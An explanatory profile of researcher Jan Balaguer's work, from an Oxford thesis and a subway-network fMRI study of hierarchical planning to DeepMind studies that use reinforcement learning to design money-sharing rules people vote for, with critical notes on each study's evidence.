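# Jan Balaguer: from cognitive neuroscience at Oxford to research at Google DeepMind

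## How did Jan Balaguer train, and when did DeepMind come in?

Jan Balaguer trained in cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and went on to work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Balaguer's doctoral work examined how people learn and plan when things come in nested groups. At DeepMind, Balaguer helped to design economic rules with machine learning, including a way of dividing money that most players would vote for. The *Jan Balaguer* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists papers up to 2025.

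Some terms recur throughout. A hierarchical representation stores knowledge by putting items into groups, and groups into larger groups, as a subway map puts stations into lines. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity in brain regions. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, so that it learns which actions lead to rewards. In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules, such as a tax schedule or an auction, that turns people's actions into outcomes.

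### The path to 2018

The dates for Balaguer's early career come mainly from Neurotree's *Jan Balaguer*, a page in a user-edited academic family tree, so their reliability depends on who entered them. The page lists Balaguer as a research assistant with Sid Kouider in 2011–2012, a research scientist with Christopher Summerfield in 2012–2014, and Summerfield's graduate student at Oxford from 2014 to 2017.

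Balaguer finished the doctorate (a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD) a little later than that. Balaguer wrote the thesis, *Decision-making with hierarchical representations in humans*, at Wadham College under the full name Juan del Ojo Balaguer. Its title page is dated Trinity 2018, Oxford's summer term, but the next page has Michaelmas, the autumn term. The university's archive lists a deposit date of 3 September 2018.

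Balaguer's job at DeepMind overlapped with the doctorate. Del Ojo Balaguer (2018), in *Decision-making with hierarchical representations in humans*, states that DeepMind Technologies Limited funded the work. In the acknowledgements, Balaguer thanks the company for financial and intellectual support "throughout my DPhil" and describes it as a "first job". The acknowledgements also include thanks to its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for making Balaguer part of the "DeepMind family".

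The affiliations printed on two papers fit this. *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues, 2016) lists Google DeepMind among its institutions, but this is weak evidence because Hassabis is a co-author, and his affiliation would be enough to explain the entry. *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) lists Balaguer himself at both Oxford and DeepMind. The journal received that manuscript on 17 January 2018, more than seven months before the thesis reached the archive, though authors can update an affiliation before printing.

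None of this evidence shows when Balaguer started working at DeepMind. If Neurotree's dates for the student years are right, "throughout my DPhil" implies that DeepMind's funding began in about 2014. But the acknowledgements don't make clear whether DeepMind also employed Balaguer during that time. Balaguer may have been a staff member who was also studying, or a sponsored student who took a job there partway through.

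### Learning nested groups

The thesis examines whether people use hierarchical representations when they learn and make decisions, and where in the brain this shows. Del Ojo Balaguer's broadest definition of a hierarchical representation is any that respects transitivity, meaning that if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. The experiments mostly concern the narrower case of inclusion, such as all squirrels being rodents and all rodents being mammals. Storing knowledge this way is efficient because a child who already knows about rodents can remember a squirrel as a rodent that climbs trees.

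One of the four experimental chapters is the subway study published in 2016. The first of the other three starts from a prediction about neural networks. For example, a red cog, a red triangle, a green cross and a green square can be described by a table M with a row for each object and a column for each feature, containing 1 where the object has the feature and 0 where it does not. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as M = USVᵀ. Each column of U is a pattern over the objects, the matching column of V is a pattern over the features, and the singular values on the diagonal of S measure how much of the table each pair explains. Two components have the value √3 and represent the overall average and the contrast between red and green. The other two have the value 1 and represent the differences between objects of the same colour. Strong components correspond to the top of the hierarchy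 and weak ones to the bottom.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues had shown in 2013 that deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, learn the strong components first. Balaguer reproduced this in a small simulation. The strong pair settled after about 230 updates and the weak pair after about 300. Between those points, the network classified a red cog as a triangle because it had learned that red things are often triangles. Infants overgeneralise in a similar way, for example by thinking that worms have bones.

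With Dharshan Kumaran, Balaguer designed a task to test whether adults also learn from coarse to fine within a single hour. Sixty people took part online, and the analysis included 54 of them. On each trial, participants saw the name of one of eight cartoon ponies and had to pick its three features. For one group, the features were nested, so that, for example, a pony's skin pattern determined whether it could have sunglasses. A control group learned ponies with the same feature frequencies but no nesting.

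The groups ended with similar accuracy, 88.5% and 86.0%. Both learned top-level features slightly faster, which suggests that the advantage came from how often those features appeared rather than from any hierarchy. Participants who got one feature of a pony right got the others right far more often than independent learning would produce, so they seem to have memorised each pony whole. Balaguer acknowledges that the experiment may have lacked statistical power. Ponies are also unusually easy to remember as single objects, so the result is weak evidence about hierarchies that are harder to memorise.

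The second design, made with Timothy Behrens, dropped the names and replaced ponies with triplets of fruits or vegetables. A banana might go with a pineapple or an orange, and the banana and pineapple pair might go with an avocado or a coconut. Participants saw two members of a triplet and chose the missing one from four options. On the first day, 22 people learned nested triplets, in blocks that kept the top-level ingredient constant, while 26 learned triplets with no such structure. On the second day, everybody learned nested triplets made from new ingredients, so any difference between the groups had to come from the first day.

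The two groups differed (p = 0.029). When the middle-level ingredient was missing, people with a nested first day scored 79.1% and the others 69.8%, while guessing would have given 25%. Del Ojo Balaguer interprets this as transfer of the abstract structure. But each level also had a fixed place on the screen, so participants could have carried over something much simpler, that the top slot is the easy one.

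Balaguer saw the problem and ran 17 more people with the positions shuffled. Accuracy again rose from the first day to the second, but without a control group, ordinary practice could explain the rise. Memory for the triplets was also modest. On a test without feedback, where guessing gives 50%, participants scored 55.1% after the first session and 61.8% after the second. Balaguer writes that ideally a single experiment would have had both the control group and the shuffled positions. Transfer is a reasonable but unproven interpretation of the data.

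### Brain signals for a level

The fMRI version followed the same design. Behrens collaborated again, and Maria Ruz helped collect the data. Del Ojo Balaguer recruited 35 people through the University of Granada and this time told them there was a hierarchy to find. After two days of training, the 26 who performed above chance went on to the scanner, and 20 of them gave usable data.

In one task, participants saw two fruits, then a third, and judged whether the three made a valid triplet. Regions in the left parietal cortex and left rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (towards the front of the frontal lobe) were more active when the fruit that completed a valid triplet came from the top level. In the other task, participants judged only whether two fruits came from the same day's training, so the level did not matter. Here Balaguer used repetition suppression, a brain region's tendency to respond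 less when the information it represents repeats. Both regions showed this effect when one top-level fruit followed another (p = 0.035 in parietal cortex, p = 0.019 in prefrontal cortex). Only in the parietal region did participants with a stronger effect in one task tend to have a stronger effect in the other (r = 0.56).

Other work links parietal cortex to the size of numbers, and Balaguer suggests that the brain may store a level in a hierarchy much as it stores a magnitude. This suggestion goes some way beyond the data, because the experiment could distinguish the top level from the rest but could not show whether the middle level had its own signal. Scanning time for the triplet task was short, and Balaguer says that more data collection is under way.

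### Discovering a rule

Balaguer had a smaller part in the rule-discovery chapter. According to its "Contribution" page, Summerfield and Ruz designed the experiment, programmed the task, and collected and preprocessed the data, and Monika Wasczuk helped with the collection. Balaguer did the analysis and wrote the chapter.

Eighteen people saw pairs of coloured shapes and had to work out which pairs were "targets". The hidden rule always joined two features with "or", such as a triangle on the left or anything blue on the right. There were 24 possible rules, and participants had 16 trials to find each one. In half the blocks, a familiar Greek letter told them whether colour or shape mattered on each side, which cut the possibilities to six.

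Under an "or" rule, non-targets give more definite information than targets. Suppose the pair is red on the left and blue on the right. If it is not a target, the participant can eliminate every rule containing red-left or blue-right. If it is a target, at least one of those features belongs to the rule, but the participant does not know which. A good reasoner should therefore take special care to learn from non-targets.

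To measure what people did, del Ojo Balaguer began with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which sets the probability of a rule to zero as soon as a trial contradicts it. The fitted model softens that step with an idea from reinforcement learning:

P_new(r) = (1 − α) × P_old(r)

r is a rule that the trial has contradicted, and α is a learning rate between 0 (no learning) and 1 (ideal learning). The model has four learning rates, one for each combination of target or non-target with a correct or incorrect answer.

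People learned much more from being right than from being wrong, and more from targets than from non-targets, although simulations confirmed that neglecting non-targets hurts performance most. Without a helpful cue, the learning rate dropped clearly only for trials where the participant had wrongly said "target". Balaguer attributes this to people finding it harder to replace a failed hypothesis when there are more candidates.

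In the scans, activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex rose with uncertainty about the answer on the current trial, while activity further up and forward in the frontal lobe, and in parietal cortex, rose with uncertainty about the rule. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), a region on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe linked to control and choice, responded more strongly to correct feedback when the rule was still in doubt. Balaguer points out that the subway study had also identified the dmPFC.

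A bug in the experiment's shuffling function made targets too common early in a block and too rare late (about 40% by the last trial), so the analyses had to correct for trial number. The fitting procedure also failed to recover the two parameters that control how decisive the model's responses are, though in simulations it did recover the learning rates, on which the argument depends.

### Two papers on minds and machines

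Two papers with Summerfield's group further compare people with algorithms. The first is about learning tasks in sequence. Neural networks do this badly because training on a new task tends to overwrite the old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Flesch and colleagues had people learn by trial and error to sort pictures of trees by two unrelated rules. Some practised one rule for a long stretch before switching to the other, while others practised both rules mixed together. Those who trained in blocks did better on the final test, even though it mixed the rules and so should have favoured mixed practice. Neural networks forgot under blocked training, but they forgot less if they had first learned a good internal representation of the images without labels.

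This last point has held up reasonably well. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, still propose that a mix of supervised and unsupervised learning may help to keep tasks apart. The broader contrast between people and machines is less secure. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* challenges the view that people and simple networks learn successive tasks in fundamentally different ways. On its account, a network given a task similar to an earlier one reuses what it has, which speeds up learning but damages the old knowledge. When the new task is dissimilar, the network builds something new, more slowly and with less damage. The benefit of blocked practice could still hold, since it is a finding about human performance rather than the mechanism behind it.

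The second paper, *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, was published in January 2021 and addresses an old puzzle about gambling. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Many of the same people would take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, which is the same choice with both probabilities divided by four. Economists describe this behaviour by giving a sum x with probability p the subjective worth U = v(x) · w(p), where v and w are curves rather than straight lines. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues ask why people would have evolved such curves.

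Their answer is noise. They assume that people read the numbers accurately but compare the gambles imprecisely, so that the chance of picking gamble 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(U₁ − U₂)/σ))

where a larger σ means a noisier decision. With σ at zero, straight lines earn the most. With any noise, the best curves flatten out at high values. Bending the numbers does reverse a few choices that should have gone the other way, but it also pushes most close comparisons apart, and noise is then less likely to tip them. This produces the familiar curve for money but not the one for probability, which people typically overweight when it is small and underweight when it is large. To get that shape, Juechems and colleagues had to assume as well that people dislike unpredictable outcomes.

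They tested this on 200 people online and kept the 167 who performed clearly better than chance. One group played the gamble they chose and won or lost. The other always received the gamble's average value, so probability was just another number to multiply. The theory predicts the usual probability curve in the first group and a simple flattening curve in the second. Bayesian model comparison favoured the predicted model in both groups. The probability that this model was the more common of the two among participants was above 0.95 in the first group and above 0.99 in the second. Theories that attribute the noise to reading the numbers predict no difference between the groups, since both read the same kind of display.

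That is good evidence against the rival theories but somewhat weaker evidence for a dislike of unpredictability, because people who always receive the product of two numbers may start to treat the numbers alike for other reasons. Juechems and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also doesn't explain why losses weigh more than equal gains.

All four authors say they contributed equally. Balaguer helped conceive the simulations and experiments, and collected the data with Keno Juechems. The manuscript lists Oxford's psychology department as Balaguer's only affiliation, with a Google email address for correspondence.

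## What did the subway study with Hugo Spiers and Demis Hassabis find?

In the subway study, people travelling through an invented network took longer over each move when they had more line changes ahead. The number of stations ahead made no clear difference. Balaguer and colleagues take this as evidence that people plan hierarchically, in lines rather than single stations. The study appeared in the journal *Neuron* in May 2016, and Balaguer later used it as Chapter 4 of the thesis.

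According to the contribution statement, Balaguer and Summerfield helped design the study, analysed the data and drafted the article, and Balaguer also collected the data. Hugo Spiers, of University College London, and Demis Hassabis, of DeepMind, contributed to the design and revised the text. In a short notice about the study, the University of Oxford names only Balaguer and Summerfield and mentions a collaboration with DeepMind.

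### Why plan in lines?

One way to plan is to imagine every possible move, then every move that could follow it, and so on. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of moves. With four directions available at every station, ten moves allow 4¹⁰ sequences, or just over a million.

Grouping the stations makes a plan much shorter. To get from Marble Arch to King's Cross on the London Underground, a traveller can take the Central Line to Oxford Circus and change to the Victoria Line. That plan has two parts, however many stations lie along the way, whereas a "flat" plan lists every station. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) add in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* that hierarchies can help people discover new ways of behaving.

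In large networks the saving can be enormous. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, consider a planner that works out the broad route first and fills in the details only for the next stretch. With N places arranged efficiently in L levels, the effort of finding the next moves is roughly

N^(1/L) + L

For a billion places in nine levels, that comes to 10 + 9 = 19 units of effort, compared with a billion for a flat planner.

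The subway study tests whether the effort of keeping a plan in mind grows with the number of stations left, as it should if the plan is flat, or with the number of line changes left, as it should if the plan is hierarchical.

### From the map to the scanner

Participants learned the network two days before the scan. It had four coloured lines, and the stations had names such as Mandela and Budapest. They made practice journeys for 45 minutes, with the map on screen for ten seconds before each one and no time limit on their moves. Changing lines took an extra key press and a one-second wait. Ten quizzes during the practice tested whether they knew the right first move.

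On the day of the scan, participants saw the map one last time and did a practice block. In the scanner, they had to navigate from memory. The screen showed the names of the current station and the destination, the colour of the destination's line and the available directions, but did not indicate which line they were on. They had three seconds to press north, south, east or west. Participants earned money for reaching the destination, but the program could cancel a journey at any step and did so about half the time, so they had a reason to take the shortest route.

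The team recruited 22 people, including Balaguer. They excluded two for making a wrong move on more than 20% of journeys but don't say whether he was one of them, so the 20 people in the analysis may include someone who knew the hypothesis. On average, each person made 88.8 journeys of about 5.5 steps. On 78.3% of journeys, every move brought the traveller closer to the destination.

### Four distances to the goal

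At each step, the researchers calculated four distances along the shortest route:

- D_S is the number of stations left to travel.
- D_L is the number of line changes left.
- D_X is the number of exchange stations left, including those where the traveller stays on the same line.
- D_U, the "U-turn cost", measures how far the route doubles back.

The last of these has a formula:

D_U = D_S − |x_a − x_b| − |y_a − y_b|

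Here (x_a, y_a) and (x_b, y_b) are the map coordinates of the current station and the goal. The two subtracted terms add up to the distance on a complete street grid, so D_U is the number of extra moves the traveller must make because of the layout of the lines.

In an invented example, a traveller goes from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The traveller rides the red line three stops east to (3, 0), passing an exchange with a green line at (1, 0), then changes to the blue line, which runs two stops north and one stop west to the goal. The journey takes six moves, but would take only four on a complete grid.

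| Position on the invented journey | D_S | D_L | D_X | D_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 |
| Past the green exchange, (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 0 − 2 = 2 |
| On the blue line, (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

Between the start and (2, 0), D_S and D_X fall while D_L and D_U stay the same. Researchers can use differences like this to estimate the effect of each distance separately.

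### Slower with more lines ahead

Balaguer and colleagues put all four distances into one regression for response times and another for brain activity, so that each distance could explain only what the others could not. In the table, t is the average effect divided by its standard error, so values further from zero are stronger evidence of an effect. The brain values come from the most responsive point in each region, so they are larger than a regional average would be. The premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, responded on both sides of the brain, and the table gives the value for the left side.

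| Distance | Response time | dmPFC | Premotor cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations, D_S | t = 1.26, p = 0.223 | no effect | t = 6.62 |
| Line changes, D_L | t = 3.46, p = 0.003 | t = 5.21 | t = 6.58 |
| Exchange stations, D_X | t = −0.49, p = 0.628 | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |
| U-turn cost, D_U | t = 4.26, p < 0.001 | t = 5.63 | t = 6.51 |

The response times fit a hierarchical plan, and the lack of any effect for D_X makes it less likely that people were just counting the places where they might have to choose. The U-turn effect suggests that they also remembered the shape of the map. But the article doesn't directly compare the effects of lines and stations on response times, so a significant result for lines and a non-significant one for stations don't establish that lines matter more.

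The training taught people the lines by colour and made every switch between lines slower, so the grouping was hard to miss. The result is good evidence that people can use a hierarchy they have learned, but it doesn't show whether they would form one unprompted.

### What the brain signals add

The dmPFC and the premotor cortex were both more active when more line changes remained. The premotor cortex was also more active at the stations before a line change than at those after it (t = 3.24, p < 0.003). There was no such drop when travellers passed through an exchange and stayed on their line (p > 0.9). This is consistent with the idea that changing lines completes one part of the plan and leaves less to keep in mind.

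The premotor cortex also responded to the number of stations. Balaguer and colleagues mistakenly write in the discussion that it did not, and Balaguer dropped that claim from the thesis. Balaguer is also more cautious about behaviour in the thesis abstract, reporting only "a hierarchical cost" in response times, whereas the article's abstract describes people executing "a hierarchically organized plan".

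The researchers compared patterns of activity across separate scanning runs to find out whether any brain region represented the current line. In the dmPFC, patterns from the same line resembled each other more than patterns from different lines did (t = 7.49). The effect disappeared when they shuffled the assignment of stations to lines, and they found no effect of travel direction in this region in a separate test. But stations on the same line also tend to be close together on the map. Shuffling separates these nearby stations too, so the dmPFC may represent rough location rather than the line itself.

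The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, became more active as fewer stations remained before the goal (t = 5.80). The hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, did the same, but only in an analysis that left out the other three distances, so this result can't separate closeness in stations from closeness in lines.

Balaguer and colleagues suggest that the premotor cortex maintains the plan while the dmPFC turns it into behaviour, because people whose dmPFC responded more strongly to line changes were also slowed more by them (R = 0.39, p < 0.05). The premotor cortex showed no such correlation. This evidence is weak, since the p-value appears to be one-tailed and a two-tailed test on 20 people would give about 0.09. The dmPFC correlation was stronger for stations (R = 0.6), although the region showed no overall response to them,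 and the researchers acknowledge that its contribution may differ between people.

The experiment also reveals little about how people initially form a plan. Brain activity while participants first read the start and destination was not convincingly related to any of the distances. There were few such moments to analyse, so the study could have missed a real signal.

It is also unclear how the mind represents a "line". It could be a group of places, such as the stations on the yellow line, or a policy for moving, such as "keep going straight until the exchange". A part of the visual cortex that often responds to colour became more active at line changes, as if people were recalling the colour of the new line. This would support the first reading, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Del Ojo Balaguer adds that each button always meant the same direction,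 so people might have been planning in button presses. The network also had only one level of grouping, from stations to lines.

### Later tests

Tomov and colleagues adapted the task to test whether people form groups that nobody has shown them. Their first network was a ring of ten stations with no lines or colours. During training, the journeys from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, and from 10 to 7 came up repeatedly. If people group stations that belong to the same journeys, they should form the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10.

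Participants had to travel from station 6 to station 1. Both routes took five moves, but the one through station 5 crossed one boundary between groups and the one through station 7 crossed two. Of 87 people, 58 set off towards station 5 (p = 0.003). With station 10 removed, the route through station 7 became shorter, yet 53 of 78 people still went through station 5 (p = 0.002). In another version, people were slower to cross a boundary between groups than to make equally practised moves within a group.

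Unlike in the subway training, people in these experiments formed the groups themselves. A grouping of places also explains the results better than a policy, or stored sequence of moves, at least in this task. The practised journey ran from 4 to 6, but the test required people to leave 6 in the opposite direction, and a stored sequence of moves would not have taken them that way.

The preference weakened when people could see the whole map. Only 52 of 119 took the longer route, and neither route had a significant majority. Their practice still affected them, since only 21 of 90 and 22 of 88 took the longer route in two control groups that had practised random journeys. Tomov and colleagues think a visible map makes flat planning easy enough to do. The subway participants had to work from memory, so their results may not apply well to planning with a map in hand.

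Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, offer a more general account that could explain this. They propose that people split up a task to reduce the computation needed for planning while still performing well, and they tested the idea with 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks. If they are right, people have less reason to plan hierarchically when flat planning takes little computation. Such preferences may not be unique to people, since *Learning to Decompose* reports human-like choices of subgoals in neural networks trained to find their way through graphs.

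Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) also provide some evidence about how plans form. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, they tracked the eyes of 34 people who studied a map for 15 seconds before steering a boat through it in virtual reality. People's gaze began broadly, then narrowed and moved back towards the starting point, whereas a flat search should spread outwards from the start. Where they looked was best predicted by critical spots, where blocking or opening a passage would most change the available routes. This fits a plan that begins with subgoals and fills in the details later. The evidence is indirect, because someone might also look over the whole map, choose a route by other means and then rehearse it.

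In *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation*, Huang, Bisby and colleagues (2026) report hippocampal rhythms consistent with a code for the sequence of upcoming locations. If the rhythms do encode this sequence, people may keep a place-by-place record of the route alongside the hierarchical plan. Having both would be compatible with the subway results, in which different brain regions tracked lines and closeness to the goal.

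*Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the role of the dmPFC. The researchers scanned 50 people who translated pairs of coloured shapes into a four-symbol code, remembered it and then typed it. Different shapes could stand for the same code. The buttons changed places at random, so people could not prepare particular finger movements. While people waited to type, activity patterns in the dmPFC depended on the code rather than on the shapes (p = 0.014 after correction). A further analysis tested whether the same pattern returned when people typed the code, but no result was significant after correction.

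Alejandro and colleagues cite the subway study as agreeing with their own. Both results link the upper inner frontal lobe to abstract plans, but they may come from different parts of it, because Alejandro and colleagues' dmPFC effect peaks about three centimetres further forward than the subway study's effect for line changes.

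## What is Balaguer's work on rules that people prefer?

At DeepMind, Balaguer helped to develop Democratic AI, a method that trains a system to find a rule for sharing money that most players will vote for. Raphael Koster (spelled Köster on some papers), Balaguer and colleagues presented the method in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2022). The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists Koster and Balaguer as equal first authors. It credits them and six colleagues jointly with the ideas, analysis, experiments and writing, so it doesn't show what each person did.

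Mechanism design, the study of how to choose such rules, usually starts from a goal that the designer picks, such as maximizing total wealth. Koster and colleagues wanted to avoid picking a goal themselves, because AI researchers may be biased or unlike the wider population, so they looked for rules that people would vote for.

### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds for real money. In every round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and three "tail" players receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

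Koster and colleagues began with three rules from political philosophy:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their endowment that players put in, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10.

In an invented round, the head player has 10 coins and the tail players have 4 each. The head player puts in 5 coins, and the tail players put in 4, 2 and 0. The 11 coins in the fund grow to 17.6. The table shows each player's payout from the fund, followed in brackets by their final total, which includes the coins they kept.

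| Player | Put in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 of 10 | 4.4 (9.4) | 8.0 (13.0) | 4.4 (9.4) |
| Tail 1 | 4 of 4 | 4.4 (4.4) | 6.4 (6.4) | 8.8 (8.8) |
| Tail 2 | 2 of 4 | 4.4 (6.4) | 3.2 (5.2) | 4.4 (6.4) |
| Tail 3 | 0 of 4 | 4.4 (8.4) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (4.0) |

Under equal shares, tail 3 puts in nothing and ends with almost twice as much as tail 1, who puts in everything. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to free-ride but leaves the head player far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards tail 1 for giving everything, but the head player puts in 5 coins and gets only 4.4 back.

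In Experiment 1, 756 people played under these rules. Over time, head players contributed less under equal shares and more under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat when endowments were unequal. A popular rule therefore has to give the three poorer players enough to win their votes without discouraging the player with the most to invest.

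### Training on simulated voters

Training a system directly on people would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They collected more than 4,000 sets of pilot data from people playing under various rules, then trained neural networks to predict each person's next contribution from the game so far.

The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to their endowment. The team therefore set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B at

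1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (a − b)))

where a and b are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the endowment per round. Someone with 4 coins a round who receives 40 coins in total under A and 36 under B has a = 10 and b = 9, and votes for A about 80% of the time.

To find a strong rival for the system to train against, the researchers defined a whole family of rules:

payout = v × relative + (1 − v) × absolute

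absolute = 1.6 × [w × c + (1 − w) × c′]

relative = 1.6 × (C/P) × [w × f + (1 − w) × f′]

Here c is the player's contribution in coins and f is that contribution as a fraction of the endowment. The averages for the other three players are c′ and f′, and C and P are the sums of contributions and fractions over all four players. The setting w controls how much a player's own contribution matters, and v controls whether it counts in coins or as a fraction. With w = 1, the rule is libertarian at v = 0 and liberal egalitarian at v = 1. With w = ¼, everyone gets an equal share. The liberal egalitarian rule won a simulated tournament.

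Another neural network then learned to divide the fund. It took the four players' endowments and contributions for the current round and output each player's share. At each training step, the network divided the fund in 512 simulated games, and the liberal egalitarian rule divided it in another 512. The simulated players cast 2,048 votes, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network to win more of them. After 10,000 steps, the researchers froze the network and tested it on new people. They repeated this cycle, using new human data to improve the simulated players.

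In the tests, groups of four people played ten rounds under each of two rules and had to work out from experience what each rule did. Then they voted for the one they preferred. If three of the four chose rule A, the group had a 75% chance of playing a few more paid rounds under A, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

### How people voted

| Experiment | Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
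|---|---|---|
| 2 | Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| 2 | Libertarian | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| 2 | Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| 3 | Rule trained on "rational" simulated players | 421 of 736 (57.2%) |
| 4 | Trained human referees | 62.4%, with 244 players recruited |

The result against the liberal egalitarian rule is probably slightly too high. The preprint's counts for the separate endowments add up to 951 votes out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The article also gives the sample for Experiment 2 as 2,508 people. That equals 1,768 plus the 740 in the libertarian comparison, so it seems to leave out the 776 people in the strict egalitarian comparison.

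The margin over the liberal egalitarian rule also depended on inequality, and the evidence that people prefer the learned rule is weakest where inequality was greatest. When everyone had 10 coins, the learned rule won 64.5% of the votes. When the tail players had only 2, it won 43.5%. The article combines these votes with those from groups whose tail players had 4 coins, which gives 47.4%, and reports no reliable difference. But its one-tailed test checked only whether the learned rule won, so it could not have detected a loss.

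Experiment 3 tested whether the method needed human data. The rival rule was trained the same way, but with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid mainly the three tail players, who formed a majority. Real head players then stopped contributing, and everyone ended up poorer. With equal endowments, the two rules did about equally well.

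For Experiment 4, Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Players still preferred the learned rule. The referees were less willing to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had. But the referees had only a few practice games, so the result doesn't show what experienced people could design.

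The learned rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, with a penalty added. It offsets unequal starts by paying people according to the fraction they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. People voted mostly, though not entirely, out of self-interest. In a survey after the vote, the best predictor of their choices was which referee they thought would make them better off.

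### Learning without a rival rule

Democratic AI still depended on the researchers' judgement, because they chose the family of rival rules and the formula for voting. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to do without both in *HCMD-zero*, short for "human-centred mechanism design zero".

The researchers used the same investment game, but each group played twice under the same rule and then voted for the game they preferred. The two games differed only because people happened to behave differently, but the votes still showed what kinds of game people liked. The researchers trained one model to predict contributions and another to predict votes. They then improved the rule by having it compete against a copy of itself for simulated votes, and showed the new version to new people.

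Repeating the cycle matters because people adapt to the rule they play under. Models from early cycles became steadily worse at predicting behaviour in later ones. A designer needs an accurate model of how people will respond to a good rule, but can't observe those responses until the rule exists. HCMD-zero deals with this by developing the rule in stages.

The process started from a random rule and took seven cycles and 1,656 participants. It used 1,242 ten-round games, compared with 4,809 for the first method, some of which were incomplete. The final rule was similar to the one from Democratic AI. As training went on, the rule penalised low contributions more. For example, when the tail players each put in 2 of their 8 coins and the head player put in nothing, the head player received about 17% of the fund after four cycles of training and 6.1% after seven.

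In a test with new people, the rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule (p < 0.06). This narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so it is suggestive evidence that people preferred the rule. The similarity to the earlier rule is more convincing, because the system reached a similar rule from a random start with much less data.

### Designing for players who adapt

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, looked at adaptation more directly. Their designer learns from what happens while the players are still learning, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rule m stays fixed while each player's strategy p improves in small steps:

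p(t + 1) = p(t) + α × ∂R_p/∂p(t)

R_p is the player's payoff and α is the step size. The derivative shows which change in strategy would raise the payoff. After a number of these steps, the outer loop changes the rule once:

m_new = m + β × ∂(ΣR_m)/∂m

ΣR_m is the designer's total payoff over the inner loop, and β is another step size. The second derivative includes the effect of m on what the players learn. New players then start from scratch under the new rule. The researchers also made a version for cases where the designer can't see how the players learn. It tries many slightly different rules and moves towards those that worked best.

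They tested the method on 12 two-player games in which each player has two options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The trained designer did as well as the best alternative strategy in 11 games and clearly better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The alternatives included tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

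In these games the designer is one of the two players and maximises its own payoff. The method works for any goal, so whether it benefits the other players depends on the goal someone chooses. A second test used a version of the investment game, with the players' total earnings as the goal. The learned rule produced higher earnings than four standard rules, both with simulated players and in a study with 236 groups of people. The human evidence is less secure because many participants dropped out. The researchers replaced their moves with random ones and later excluded the random moves from the analysis, which removed 39% of the responses.

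### Cooperation and common resources

Balaguer also co-authored two larger studies that used similar methods for other goals. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played a game on a network. Players could pay a small cost to benefit all their neighbours, and an AI planner recommended which links to make or break. By the last round, 77.7% of players with the planner cooperated, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed. The planner moved selfish players into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, whereas earlier approaches had kept selfish players away from cooperative ones.

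Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a shared pool that could run out. An AI planner divided resources from the pool among four people, who could keep them or return some, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. The planner's goal was to maximize the total that players kept over the whole game. In the first experiment, players kept about 150% more in total under the planner than under the best of three simple rules. The planner cut off people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in March 2025 as *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*.

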